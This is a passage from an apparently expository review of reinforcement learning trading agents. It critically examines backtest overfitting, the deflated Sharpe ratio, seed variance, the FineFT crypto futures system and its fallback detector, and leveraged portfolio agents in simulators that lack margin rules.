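A second correction, from *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014), compares the chosen agent's Sharpe ratio with the best that luck alone would produce. It is designed to correct for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution.

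Let N be the number of trials, T the number of daily returns and S the agent's Sharpe ratio per day. The first step is to compute the benchmark S₀, the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N trials without skill:

S₀ = s × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718N))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio estimates, and z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The second step converts the gap between S and S₀ into a probability:

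DSR = Φ((S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − aS + (k − 1)S²/4))

Φ is the normal distribution function, a is the skewness of the returns and k is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for fat tails. Negative skewness and fat tails both increase the denominator, so the same positive gap gives a lower result. A result near 1 means the record is hard to explain by luck and selection.

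For the best of the 100 agents, an ordinary test against zero gives a 99.4% probability that the true Sharpe ratio is positive. The deflated version gives 50%, because the agent's Sharpe ratio is what we would expect from the best of 100 agents with no skill. The agent would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 to reach 95%.

Counting the trials is hard. If the developer of those 100 agents enters N = 10 instead of 100, the same record scores 83%. Using the full count can also be too severe, because agents that learn from the same prices often hold similar portfolios, so 100 of them may amount to far fewer independent trials. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged every trial, 545 by the time it evaluated its planned strategies on 139 days of data. The benchmark for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, equivalent to a yearly ratio above 4. None of the strategies came close.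 The study deflated its later exploratory strategies using all 1,620 trials, which raised the benchmark again.

### What happened to backtested strategies afterwards

Two large collections of strategies let researchers compare backtests with later results. Most of the strategies didn't use reinforcement learning, but people selected them by backtest in much the same way.

In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 strategies that users had built on Quantopian, an online platform for writing trading algorithms. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later results covered June 2015 to February 2016, according to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. Any one backtest measure explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in the later results, and for annual returns the correlation was negative. But a yearly Sharpe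 ratio measured over the later period of about eight months has a standard error of about 1.2, so even strategies with real skill would have shown a weak relationship. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further it fell short afterwards, which noise in the later period can't explain.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and sold to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and the live period, according to the abstract of their 2017 study, reproduced by Alpha Architect (2018).

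A loss of that size matters far more to an investor who borrows. Suppose an agent has a backtested Sharpe ratio of S and a true ratio of qS. Under the growth formula, an account at the full Kelly leverage implied by the backtest grows by S² × (q − ½) a year relative to cash, so it falls behind cash whenever more than half the backtested ratio disappears. With S = 1.13 and a deterioration of 73%, the account loses about 26% a year, even though the agent's true Sharpe ratio is positive. Half Kelly roughly breaks even. An investor who reduced the backtested ratio by 73% before setting leverage would use 1.9 instead of 7, and the account would grow at about 5% a year.

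*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN* reports earlier work that found high Sharpe ratios need a small reduction and low ones need a large reduction, because a low ratio is more likely to be a false positive.

### One configuration, many results

Chance also affects training. A random seed is the number that sets an agent's initial network weights and the random actions it tries. Two agents with identical settings but different seeds can learn quite different policies.

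*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) shows how much results can vary with the random seed. One of its baselines, a PPO system that learns trading signals, had a Sharpe ratio on the test data of 1.33 with seed 42 and −3.06 with seed 0. The average over three seeds was −0.76, with a standard deviation of 2.20. The study's own system scored 1.87, but only from a single full run, and the study lists the missing data on seed variation as a limitation.

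Lin and colleagues trained 100 agents to measure how much their results varied. Two of them returned 1,128% and 2,222% on the test data, against 240% for holding every share, so anyone who had trained only one of those two could have reported a very large gain. The team also trained the same configuration five times with the same seed on the same device, and the results ranged from 83 percentage points below the passive portfolio to 307 points above it. They traced the difference to the order in which the graphics processor did its arithmetic, which can change from run to run. A difference in the last digits of a score can probably change which share is the last to be included in the portfolio, and the agent's training data and later updates then diverge.

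Comparisons based on a few random seeds are unreliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work on a set of Atari games in which comparing algorithms on five runs per game produced a false positive more than half the time. That work recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of runs and averages the rest.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a developer can use validation data to pick out the good agents. They tried eight changes to their training settings and chose a threefold higher learning rate because it did best on three held-out years. They then trained 100 new agents, and the median validation result rose from 6.0% above an equal-weight portfolio to 13.3%, an improvement too large to attribute to chance. On the test data, 35 of the new agents beat the passive portfolio, compared with 29 of the old ones, a difference that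 could easily be due to chance.

Among the original 100 agents, those with better validation scores tended to do better on the test data, with a rank correlation of 0.25. Among the 100 tuned agents, the correlation was 0.02, apparently because their settings had already been chosen by validation score. Validation still helped in deciding when to stop training the original agents. Their median test result was 46 points better at the stage validation picked than at the end of training.

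A developer can also average the agents instead of choosing one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) trains five networks with different seeds each year and holds the average of their portfolios. Averaging cancels much of the randomness from training and avoids selecting a seed that was merely lucky. It can't cancel an error that all five networks learned from the same ten years of prices, such as an average return that happened to be high in that period.

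### Learned policies against equal weights

Equal weighting puts the same share of the account in every asset and requires no estimates. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal found that none of 14 optimisation models consistently beat equal weighting out-of-sample across seven datasets. In its two main versions, an investor either restores equal weights at regular intervals or buys equal amounts once and lets the weights drift. *When News Gets Old* (2026), a study of weekly stock allocation, tests its agents against both. The choice of version can change how many agents beat the benchmark. For the shares Lin and colleagues used, daily rebalancing returned 22 percentage points less than letting the weights drift, and 36 of their 100 agents beat the rebalanced version, compared with 29 for the drifting one.

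Kashif and Ślepaczuk (2026) ran the longest recent test, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diversified Portfolio Management Across Global Equity Markets*. They trained five configurations of SAC on the shares of the Nasdaq-100, the Nikkei 225 and the Euro Stoxx 50, using data from January 2003 to March 2026. The configurations differed in network type, reward and whether the agent could hold cash. They used walk-forward testing with the same rolling windows as Sood and colleagues, and sixteen of these windows give test results from April 2009 onwards. They also reconstructed each index's membership on each date, so failed companies stay in the data.

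Equal weighting had a higher Sharpe ratio than the agents in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five configurations in each of three markets. The exception was an agent on the Euro Stoxx 50, with a ratio of 0.58 against 0.57. The equal-weight portfolio held the same preselected group of shares with high recent returns that the agents chose from, so the agents' shortfall came from their learned weights rather than the preselection.

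| Market | Equal weights | Five SAC agents | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Nikkei 225 | 0.66 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Euro Stoxx 50 | 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.43 |

The agents look better against the index funds. On the Euro Stoxx 50, all five agents had a higher Sharpe ratio than the fund, and four earned a return that their exposure to the fund didn't explain, significant at the 10% level Kashif and Ślepaczuk chose. But they ran 15 such regressions, so one or two should pass at that level by chance. The four significant results also aren't independent, because the agents traded the same shares in the same years. No agent's average return was significantly higher than the index fund's in any market.

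Lower risk is the best argument for the learned policies. One agent decided how much to keep in cash, then divided the rest among shares. On the Euro Stoxx 50 its maximum drawdown was 29.9%, compared with 39.4% for equal weights, and its drawdown was also smaller in the other two markets. A leveraged investor would value that more than a slightly higher return. The agent also traded about 11 to 19% of its portfolio a day, at an assumed cost of 0.02% of the amount traded. On the Nasdaq-100, these trading costs come to 0.7% a year. They would be 3.5% at five times the assumed rate, which is still below what Lin and colleagues charged. Kashif and Ślepaczuk didn't retrain their agents under higher costs.

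Other studies favour the learned policy more clearly. Sood and colleagues' policy, described earlier, did better than mean-variance optimisation, but they did not compare it with equal weights. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) combines PPO with rules for different market regimes and trades funds that track three US share indices. In single runs, it had the highest total return and Sharpe ratio of all the methods tested on each fund. When the study repeated the S&P 500 test with five seeds, PPO-HRAP still had the highest average return among the reinforcement learning methods. Its return varied little between seeds, so that result looks robust to the choice of seed. However, a version of SAC had a better average Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown in the repeated test.

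Lin and colleagues' negative result doesn't rule out that a network can learn a profitable policy either. They trained the same network to imitate the 60-day rule described earlier, and 27 of 32 runs beat rebalanced equal weights. They already knew that the rule worked in the test period, so this result shows what the network can represent but is weak evidence about future profits. When they continued training eight of the imitators with PPO, the median return fell from 387% to 199%.

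Overfitting doesn't fully explain these results, because an overfitted agent should do well on its training data. Over the training years, the median PPO agent returned 116%, while a typical portfolio of 15 random shares, bought once and held, returned 377%. Much of the gap came from trading costs. The random actions that PPO tries during training raised turnover so much that they lowered a good policy's score even before the algorithm had updated it. The comparison with a random portfolio revealed this problem, which a test for overfitting would have missed.

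An agent can beat equal weights and still be unsafe to run with borrowed money. *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* tests portfolios on 31 groups of US shares and funds from 2020 to 2023. In the ten groups of volatile shares, the equal-weight portfolio had a median maximum drawdown of 44.5%. Under the American margin rules described earlier, an investor who held that portfolio from its peak at a leverage of 2 would have faced a margin call after a 33% fall.

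## Reinforcement learning agents trading crypto futures at five times leverage

Most research on learned trading policies concerns markets with little or no borrowing. In *FineFT*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested their system of the same name against twelve baselines at five times leverage. FineFT trains several agents for different market conditions and stops opening positions when the market looks unfamiliar. In 40 of the 48 baseline runs, the account at some point fell to less than half of its earlier peak.

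### Thirteen methods on four coins

Each method traded perpetual futures on one coin at a time: Bitcoin, Ether, BNB (Binance's token) or DOT (Polkadot's token). Qin and colleagues used data in five-minute steps, training on 2022, validating on the first five months of 2023 and testing on the months that followed in 2023. At each step an agent received about 300 technical indicators and its own position, then chose one of nine target positions from fully short to fully long. The reward was the change in account value. Each trade cost 0.02% of its value, plus any loss from using up the best prices in the order book.

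Two of the baselines are fixed trading rules and the other ten learn from data. The table gives the test-period returns of FineFT and seven of the baselines, with maximum drawdowns in brackets.

| Method | Approach | BNB | Bitcoin | DOT | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | one policy | −60% (67%) | +20% (58%) | −66% (74%) | −46% (63%) |
| DRA | PPO with a memory of recent inputs | −65% (73%) | +22% (58%) | −65% (73%) | −47% (63%) |
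| EDQN | ensemble of Q-learners | −65% (73%) | +25% (59%) | −66% (74%) | −46% (63%) |
| RAQR | Q-learning that avoids the worst outcomes | −69% (73%) | +3% (51%) | −4% (5%) | −6% (6%) |
| WINOW | favours whatever worked recently | +87% (35%) | −34% (55%) | −82% (83%) | +26% (38%) |
| EHFT | one agent picks among specialists | −69% (74%) | +33% (43%) | +89% (57%) | +49% (48%) |
| MHFT | one agent combines specialists | −50% (68%) | −26% (48%) | +220% (32%) | −75% (82%) |
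| FineFT | specialists and a fallback | +84% (15%) | +77% (24%) | +18% (22%) | +39% (17%) |

Of the 48 baseline runs, 36 lost money and 33 had a maximum drawdown above 60%. Results for the same method also varied by coin, with MHFT more than tripling its money on DOT but losing three quarters of it on Ether.

Most of the baselines were designed for trading without leverage, and Qin and colleagues trained them with FineFT's settings wherever a baseline had the same setting. Some of them might have lost less with separate tuning.

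### Agents that traded once

On BNB, DRA and EDQN have identical results on all six measures Qin and colleagues report, including volatility and drawdown. On DOT, PPO and EDQN also match on all six. Different algorithms are very unlikely to produce identical results unless they held the same position throughout.

An appendix on trading behaviour largely confirms this. DRA and EDQN each changed position once on BNB during the whole test. Across the four coins, a learned baseline changed position exactly once in nine of 40 runs, despite receiving 300 indicators every five minutes for months.

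According to the appendix, DRA took half of the maximum position and EDQN a quarter. In equal accounts, DRA should have lost twice as much as EDQN, but both lost 64.79%. Perhaps Qin and colleagues measured returns against the money each position required, not the whole account. The trading limits also suggest this. Each account started with $100,000 and could hold at most 100 BNB. BNB trades at $232 to $244 in a July 2023 price chart from the conference version (Qin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), so the largest position was worth about $24,000. A long position of that size can't lose 64.79% of the account, which is about $65,000. The evidence for a fixed position is good, but the true leverage of these accounts is uncertain.

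These agents may have settled on one fixed position because their reward was linear in profit. The position was probably long, since they gained on Bitcoin, which rose, and lost on BNB, which fell. Validation may have favoured a long position because Bitcoin rose by more than 60% in the first five months of 2023. A developer who keeps the agent with the best validation result is then likely to keep one that buys and holds.

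DQN, a plain deep Q-learner, failed in the opposite way. On Bitcoin it changed position 16,436 times, and its total trading volume was 4,120 times its maximum position. At 0.02% per trade, commissions alone came to 82% of that position's value, and the account lost 82%.

### How FineFT decides when to stop trading

FineFT starts with seven Q-learners, each a neural network that estimates the value of every available position. All seven first train on the same examples, some of which come from the sequence of trades that would have been best in hindsight. Qin and colleagues compute this sequence by working backwards through the recorded prices.

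The learners then specialise. For each recorded step, the program measures how far each learner's estimate was from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The learner with the smallest error gets a full update, its neighbours in the numbering get a half-weight update, and the others get none. A learner that is slightly better in falling markets is therefore trained more on them and improves further.

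Next, an algorithm uses the slope of the price to divide the validation months into five regimes: bear, pullback, sideways, rally and bull. Qin and colleagues backtest every learner in every regime and keep the most profitable one for each.

They also train a variational autoencoder for each regime, to recognise the market conditions its specialist has seen. One neural network, the encoder, compresses the 300 indicators into a short code with some random variation, and a second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the indicators from the code. Training minimises a loss that adds the rebuilding error to a penalty on codes that stray far from a standard normal distribution. Because each autoencoder is trained on data from only one regime, a high loss on a new input suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

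During the test, FineFT repeats these steps every five minutes:

1. Each autoencoder computes its loss on the current indicators.
2. The program converts each loss to a score, the share of that regime's reference states with a higher loss. If the autoencoder does worse on the current state than on 80% of the reference states, the score is 0.2.
3. It smooths the scores over a window of 5 to 20 hours, depending on the coin.
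4. If the highest of the five scores is above a threshold, the specialist for that regime trades.
5. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over. The fallback never opens a position. It keeps an existing one until the drawdown on that trade exceeds 5%, and then closes it.

Qin and colleagues don't specify whether the 5% refers to the price or to the leveraged account. At five times leverage, a 5% fall in price loses 25% of the account, and a 1% fall loses 5%. Their main example suggests they mean the account, because FineFT closed a BNB position before a decline in July 2023, and the whole price range on the chart is only about 5%.

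A stop-loss of this kind also depends on the price moving gradually. If the price falls 10% between two steps, an account at five times leverage loses half its equity before the fallback can act.

### How much the fallback contributed

To test the fallback, Qin and colleagues removed the threshold, so that one of the specialists always traded. On Bitcoin, this version earned more than any single specialist but less than the complete system. Over all four coins, it was only middling compared with the specialists. It started well, then lost heavily once conditions became unfamiliar. Qin and colleagues explain that all five autoencoders then had similarly high losses, so the system kept switching between specialists and paid trading costs each time.

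With the threshold in place, the fallback was in control for most of the Bitcoin test, and its share grew as the test moved further from the training period. In the conference version, the chart of these shares has an axis that starts at 85%, which suggests that the fallback's share was at least that large. On DOT, FineFT closed only two trades in the whole test, so its 18% return there came from a few decisions.

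Part of the growing share may come from how Qin and colleagues set the threshold. A regime's score is a percentile, so it averages 0.5 if the market hasn't changed. They set the threshold at 0.37 for BNB, 0.50 for Bitcoin and Ether, and 0.76 for DOT. Taking the highest of five scores makes the fallback take over less often, but at 0.76 it would be in control nearly all the time even in an unchanged market, which fits the two trades on DOT.

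They also chose the thresholds on the validation months, which they had already used to train the autoencoders. Neural networks usually reconstruct their training data better than new data from the same source, so new data would look unfamiliar even if the market had not changed. Setting the thresholds on separate held-out data would correct for this.

FineFT's small drawdowns are therefore weak evidence that the detector works. An agent that seldom opens a position and closes its losing trades early will have small drawdowns even if it trades at random times. A fair test would keep the fallback in control for the same share of the time but trigger it at random, or keep the stop-loss and remove the autoencoders, but Qin and colleagues ran neither test.

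They did vary the stop-loss and the number of agents on Bitcoin.

| Agents | Stop-loss | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 77% | 24% |
| 5 | 1% | 54% | 23% |
| 5 | 10% | 71% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 53% | 39% |
| 7 | 5% | 60% | 38% |

Qin and colleagues describe the system as robust to these settings. All five versions made money, but using three or seven agents instead of five raised the drawdown by more than half. The configuration used for the main results had the highest return on the test data. If the test results influenced the choice of configuration, the main result is too high.

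*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) more directly measures how often a fallback takes over and how much it helps, for electricity networks. A learned policy hands control to a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty is high. With a strict threshold, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from violating the network's limits in critical states. With a looser one, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. The optimiser could find a good solution by itself, whereas a trading fallback can only hold a position or sell it at the current price.

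### Checking the main claims

Qin and colleagues write that FineFT has the lowest risk on all four coins and the highest profit on two. Their results table contradicts both claims. RAQR had much smaller drawdowns than FineFT on DOT (5% against 22%) and Ether (6% against 17%). FineFT had the highest return only on Bitcoin. WINOW earned slightly more on BNB, EHFT more on Ether, and both MHFT and EHFT more on DOT.

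RAQR lost money on DOT and Ether. Its volatility there was so low that it must have held almost no position, so its small drawdowns are not impressive. FineFT was the only method that made money on all four coins, and it had the best risk-adjusted results on three.

The test is too short to establish much more. Qin and colleagues call it a six-month test, but their table of dates covers seven months and their charts of test results are dated only June to October. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of data has a standard error of about 1.4. FineFT's four ratios were 2.55, 2.13, 1.74 and 1.08, so none is two standard errors above zero.

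Testing on four coins also provides less evidence than four independent tests would, because crypto prices tend to rise and fall together. If the returns of each pair of accounts had a correlation of 0.6, the four accounts would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

Qin and colleagues argue that the fine time scale makes up for the short period, since their backtest has more than 66 times as many data points as a typical three-year daily one. But sampling the same period more often doesn't make the estimate of average return more precise. They also cite the amount of data as their reason for not repeating the training with several random seeds. More test data can't show how much the result depends on the seed, which mattered a great deal in the Taiwanese experiment.

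The FineFT paper also compares daily results using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between two methods consistently favor one of them. FineFT's daily returns beat those of eleven baselines at the 5% level. With eleven comparisons, a standard Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.45%, and only the differences from DQN, SUNRISE (another ensemble) and one of the fixed rules remain significant. The test omits WINOW, which earned more than FineFT on BNB. The evidence on drawdown is stronger, with p-values below 0.005% for all eleven baselines.

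The assumed trading cost of 0.02% may be too low. That is Binance's rate for limit orders that wait in the order book, but the agents use market orders, for which Binance has charged ordinary customers at least 0.04%. FineFT's Bitcoin trades added up to 190 times its maximum position. An extra 0.02% on that volume comes to 3.8% of the maximum position, or 19% of the account if the maximum position is five times the account.

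The most useful further evidence comes from corn futures and S&P 500 futures. Qin and colleagues trained FineFT on daily prices in both markets and tested it on nearly five years of each. On corn it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.74, against 1.27 for DQN and 1.04 for buying and holding at five times leverage. On the S&P 500 the ratios were 1.27, 1.18 and 0.88. The gap between FineFT and DQN on the S&P 500 is far too small to show that FineFT is better, and DQN was the only learned baseline. But FineFT's maximum drawdown was about 30% in both markets, while buying and holding with leverage lost more than 90% from its peak.

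### Liquidation in the simulator

Qin and colleagues built a trading simulator that, unlike many others, models liquidation. It checks whether the account's equity is below the maintenance margin before a trade and again after the price moves. If it is, the simulator sells the position at market prices, charges a higher cost and ends the run.

The simulator uses Binance's maintenance margins, which rise with position size and differ between coins. A $200,000 position backed by $40,000 of equity is liquidated after a fall of 19.6% for Bitcoin and 18.6% for DOT, a less liquid coin. The simulator also charges the funding fee, a regular payment between holders of long and short positions that keeps the price of a perpetual future close to that of the coin.

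The main gap is that the simulator uses one price every five minutes, while the exchange monitors prices continuously. If the price plunges and recovers within those five minutes, the exchange could liquidate a real account while the simulated one stays open.

### When familiar inputs lead to different returns

FineFT's autoencoders detect unusual indicator values. A policy can also fail when the usual values are followed by different returns than before, and FineFT has no direct way to detect this.

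Qin and colleagues document the problem in a volatile market, where they compressed the indicators into a single number and followed one value of it over time. In mid-October that value tended to come before falling prices, but from late October it tended to come before rising ones. An autoencoder would score both periods as equally familiar. They define a regime as the link between indicators and price movements, and add that the current indicators can't reveal it. But FineFT identifies the regime from a window of recent indicators.

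The stop-loss doesn't help here either, because it is part of the fallback. As long as the indicators look familiar, a specialist is in control and can keep a losing position or open a new one.

A controlled experiment outside finance found the same weakness. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, using nine kinds of fault. It scored each detector on how well it separated faulty moments from normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.997 when the agent's inputs shifted to a new range, but 0.636 when the inputs stayed plausible and the craft's response to its main engine changed. An ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.705 over all the faults and was never the best.

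The detector that did best on the engine fault predicts the next state from the current state and action, and measures the error. Its alarm still never went off in that test, because Mittag and colleagues had set the alarm level at the highest error seen in normal flight. A trader could monitor returns in a similar way, but a coin's next return is far harder to predict than a spacecraft's next position. If an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 suddenly lost its edge, it would take about a year of returns before their average was two standard errors below the old level, and an account at five times leverage may not last that long.

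Autoencoders can also mistake new inputs for familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), variational autoencoders trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports the same effect in networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. For one related type of model, the 2018 study traces the effect partly to the variance of the data. If something similar holds for market data, an unusually calm market could look very familiar, and a leveraged agent would then trade freely just before volatility returns. FineFT's detector mostly made the opposite error on Bitcoin, but that may not hold on other data.

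Finally, the autoencoders take only market data as input, but the danger also depends on the state of the account. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review, explains that a reinforcement learning agent can face unfamiliar interactions with its environment as well as unfamiliar input data. For the same market data, FineFT's unfamiliarity score is the same whether an account is close to liquidation or holds only cash.

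## A portfolio agent trained without margin calls

Qin and colleagues checked each simulated account against its maintenance margin, but the simulator in *Optimizing Portfolio with Two-Sided Transactions and Lending* (Habibnia and Soltanzadeh, 2024) has no such check. The agent trained in it can borrow money and hold twelve crypto futures long or short, and it gained 575.6% in a four-month test.

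### The loan and the reward

The agent uses SAC, one of the algorithms in the crypto study by Gort and colleagues. Every four hours it receives the last 48 hours of prices for each coin and outputs thirteen numbers between −1 and 1. Twelve are the coins' weights, negative for a short position, and their absolute values always sum to 1. When the thirteenth, b, is positive, the agent lends that share of the account at 3% a year, and when b is negative, it borrows at 5%.

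An account worth p then has this much capital to invest:

c = p × (1 − b)

With $1,000 and b = −0.5, the agent borrows $500 and holds positions totalling $1,500. At b = −1 it borrows $1,000, so the highest leverage the formulas allow is about 2. Habibnia and Soltanzadeh describe a state that contains only prices, so the policy's inputs don't include the agent's debt, holdings or recent losses.

The reward for each step is

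reward = (profits − 25 × (losses + costs/5)) / c

Profits appear to be the total gain on positions that made money, and losses the total loss on positions that lost money. A dollar of loss counts as much as 25 dollars of profit, and a dollar of trading costs counts as much as five dollars of profit. Habibnia and Soltanzadeh chose the factor of 25 to control downside risk.

The reward does almost nothing to control borrowing, because its formula divides by c, which includes the borrowed money. Suppose the account has $1,000 and the agent puts half into a long position in a coin that rises 2% and half into a short position in a coin that rises 1%. Without a loan, it makes $10 on the first and loses $5 on the second, so the reward is (10 − 125)/1,000, or −0.115. With a loan of $1,000, it makes $20 and loses $10, so the reward is (20 − 250)/2,000, which is also −0.115. The reward also leaves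 out loan interest. Apart from small effects through trading costs, it doesn't depend on the size of the loan, so b could settle almost anywhere in its range during training.

The reward also does not encourage diversification. Each position has its own score, and the expected reward is the average of these scores, weighted by position size, so it is highest when the agent puts everything into the coin with the best score.

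### The results

Habibnia and Soltanzadeh ran two experiments, each with twelve months of training and four of testing. The first test ran from May through August 2022 and covered both crashes in Gort and colleagues' test period. The second ran from June through September 2023, a calmer period.

| Method | Volatile period: return | Maximum drawdown | Calmer period: return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
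| Agent with the loss penalty | 575.6% | 65.5% | 145.6% | 18.4% |
| Same agent, plain return as reward | 33.6% | 30.9% | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| Mean-variance optimisation | −27.0% | 28.5% | −1.3% | 11.4% |
| CVaR optimisation | −24.9% | 27.7% | −5.3% | 11.5% |

All twelve coins fell during the first test, by 44% on average, so the agent probably made much of its profit on short positions.

The plain-return agent is a weak baseline, because Habibnia and Soltanzadeh say its training did not converge. If it had converged, the profit reward would have pushed the agent towards the borrowing limit whenever it expected to earn more than the interest.

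The agent's average return in the volatile test was 0.347% per four-hour step, with a standard deviation of 4.18%. These figures imply a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.9, but the paper reports 10.5. The same calculation for the calmer period gives 3.6, which matches the paper. Because the volatile test lasted only four months, even 3.9 is only about 2.2 standard errors above zero. Habibnia and Soltanzadeh also tuned the agent's settings but describe no validation data, so they may have chosen the settings after seeing the test results.

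The agent's returns are so volatile that if it had no edge, the typical account would lose 47% in four months.

The published formulas also appear to contain a mistake that favours the agent. They subtract the 0.05% trading fee from the size of the new position, but never from the value of the account. An agent that spends $1,000 on a coin whose price then stays the same still has $1,000, when it should have $999.50. The code that produced the results may charge the fee correctly. If it doesn't, and the agent traded an amount equal to its equity at every step, charging the fee would reduce the gain from 576% to about 370%.

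### What the missing collateral hides

The simulator assumes that the agent's orders go through instantly without moving prices and that loans need no collateral. Habibnia and Soltanzadeh acknowledge that lenders usually require collateral.

The two assumptions about orders are common, and they are reasonable for an account that starts with $1,000, as this one did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025) also makes both, but its agent can't let its cash balance go below zero, so it can never owe money. The assumption about collateral is unrealistic for an account of any size.

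During the volatile test, the price of MANA, the token of an online virtual world, rose by 42% in one four-hour step. An account that was short only MANA, at a leverage of 2, would have lost 84% of its equity in that step. The agent can't have held that position, because its worst drawdown was 65.5%, but the formulas allow it and the reward favours holding a single coin.

Whether an exchange would have closed such an account depends on the maintenance margin rate and on whether the price went higher at some point within the four hours. After the rise, $1,000 of equity has shrunk to about $155, which is 5.5% of the short position, now worth $2,845. By the liquidation formula for short positions, the exchange closes the account after a rise of 49% if the maintenance margin is 0.5%, and after a rise of 36% if it is 10%.

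A rise of more than 50% would make the account's capital c negative, and the published formulas have no rule for that. The agent would keep trading with the signs of its positions reversed, so a positive weight would produce a short position.

The large drawdown doesn't prove that the agent would have faced margin calls, though. Every four hours it chooses a new loan in proportion to its remaining equity, so after a loss it can hold no more than twice what is left. If it is long at a leverage of 2 and the price falls by 5% in each of ten steps, it loses 10% of its equity each time and ends with 35%, a drawdown of 65%. Its equity is still about 47% of its position just before each rebalancing, far above any crypto exchange's maintenance margin. An investor who bought with the same leverage and didn't trade would lose 80%. Rebalancing protects the agent from a slow decline if it can trade at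 every step, but not from a jump within a step.

Habibnia and Soltanzadeh don't publish the agent's positions or loans, but its volatility suggests that it did borrow. Its standard deviation was 4.18% per step, compared with 3.09% for MANA, the most volatile of the twelve coins. Without a loan, the agent could have reached that figure only by repeatedly picking coins that were about to make unusually large moves. The published results are not enough to count the margin calls it would have received.

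### Margin Trader

*Margin Trader* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) includes the lender's rules in the simulator. The framework supports long and short positions in shares and works with several standard algorithms, including PPO and SAC.

*Adaptive and Explainable Margin Trading via Large Language Models on Portfolio Management* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with separate accounts for long and short positions. The agent sees its available cash, loan and equity in the long account, and its equity, credit balance and how much more it may sell short in the short account. It also sees prices, technical indicators and its share holdings. It decides how many shares of each company to buy or sell, and its reward combines the change in equity with the Sharpe ratio. Because it sees its loan and equity, it can learn to trade differently when it is deep in debt, unlike Habibnia and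 Soltanzadeh's agent.

NJIT's *Research Projects on FinTech* describes two modules that enforce the account rules. The Margin Adjustment Module recalculates buying power as equity changes, so the agent can hold more after gains and must hold less after losses. The Maintenance Detection Module warns when the margin level nears the critical point. Users set the margin ratios, the maintenance requirement and the division of equity between the two accounts.

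Short positions need their own margin rules because a short seller's debt grows as the price rises. In *Clearing prices under margin calls and the short squeeze* (2021), the seller leaves the sale proceeds in a margin account and adds a deposit. The account must then always hold at least the current value of the shares plus the maintenance margin. Suppose a seller shorts 100 shares at $100 with a 50% deposit, which puts $15,000 in the account, and the maintenance margin is 30%. If the price rises to $120, the account must hold $15,600, so the seller has to add $600 or buy back about 17 shares for about $2,000 while the price is rising.

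A simulator without margin calls lets an agent with a losing short position wait for the price to come back down, so the agent is never forced to realise the loss and misses the chance to learn from it.

Gu and colleagues report that Margin Trader learned profitable strategies in both rising and falling markets and had the highest Sharpe ratio of the models they compared. These results are encouraging, but the Sharpe ratio doesn't penalise leverage, so it can't show whether the agent has learned to borrow safely. A more direct test would be to train the same agent with and without the margin rules, run both versions under the full rules, and count the forced sales.

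A fixed division between the long and short accounts can also leave money idle in one while the other runs short. In the 2024 follow-up, a language model reads company news and economic data and moves equity between the accounts. Gu and colleagues report in their abstract that this achieved three times the return and twice the Sharpe ratio of the benchmarks. Quarterly adjustments made the portfolio more volatile, and yearly ones missed market changes.

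### What happens between two steps

Even a simulator with margin accounts can leave out much of what a trading venue does. FineFT's simulator can miss a plunge that reverses within five minutes. Habibnia and Soltanzadeh's simulator uses a four-hour step, which is 48 times as long.

Habibnia and Soltanzadeh's formulas include interest on the loan but not the funding fee that FineFT's simulator charges. Long holders pay this fee when the futures price is above the coin's price and receive it when the futures price is below. A fee of 0.01% every eight hours costs a long position 11% of its value a year. At a leverage of 2, that is 22% of the account's equity, over four times the 5% that the agent pays on its loan.

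Binance requires higher maintenance margins and allows less leverage as positions grow, as Qin and colleagues explain in an appendix. The account in the volatile test grew 6.8-fold in four months. At that pace, $1,000 becomes about $300,000 after a year and $95 million after two. An agent trained under the rules for small positions would then be trading under stricter ones.

It would also move prices. By a common rule of thumb, the average cost of a large order is roughly the coin's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. If a coin's daily volatility is 5%, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs about 0.5% of the order's value, and an order for 4% costs about 1%, which is eight times as much in dollars. The agent's average profit was only 0.35% of its equity per step, so slippage of this size would quickly wipe it out. Hu and colleagues name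 market impact and liquidity among the reasons many backtested results in this field don't carry over to real trading.

### When the exchange closes winning positions

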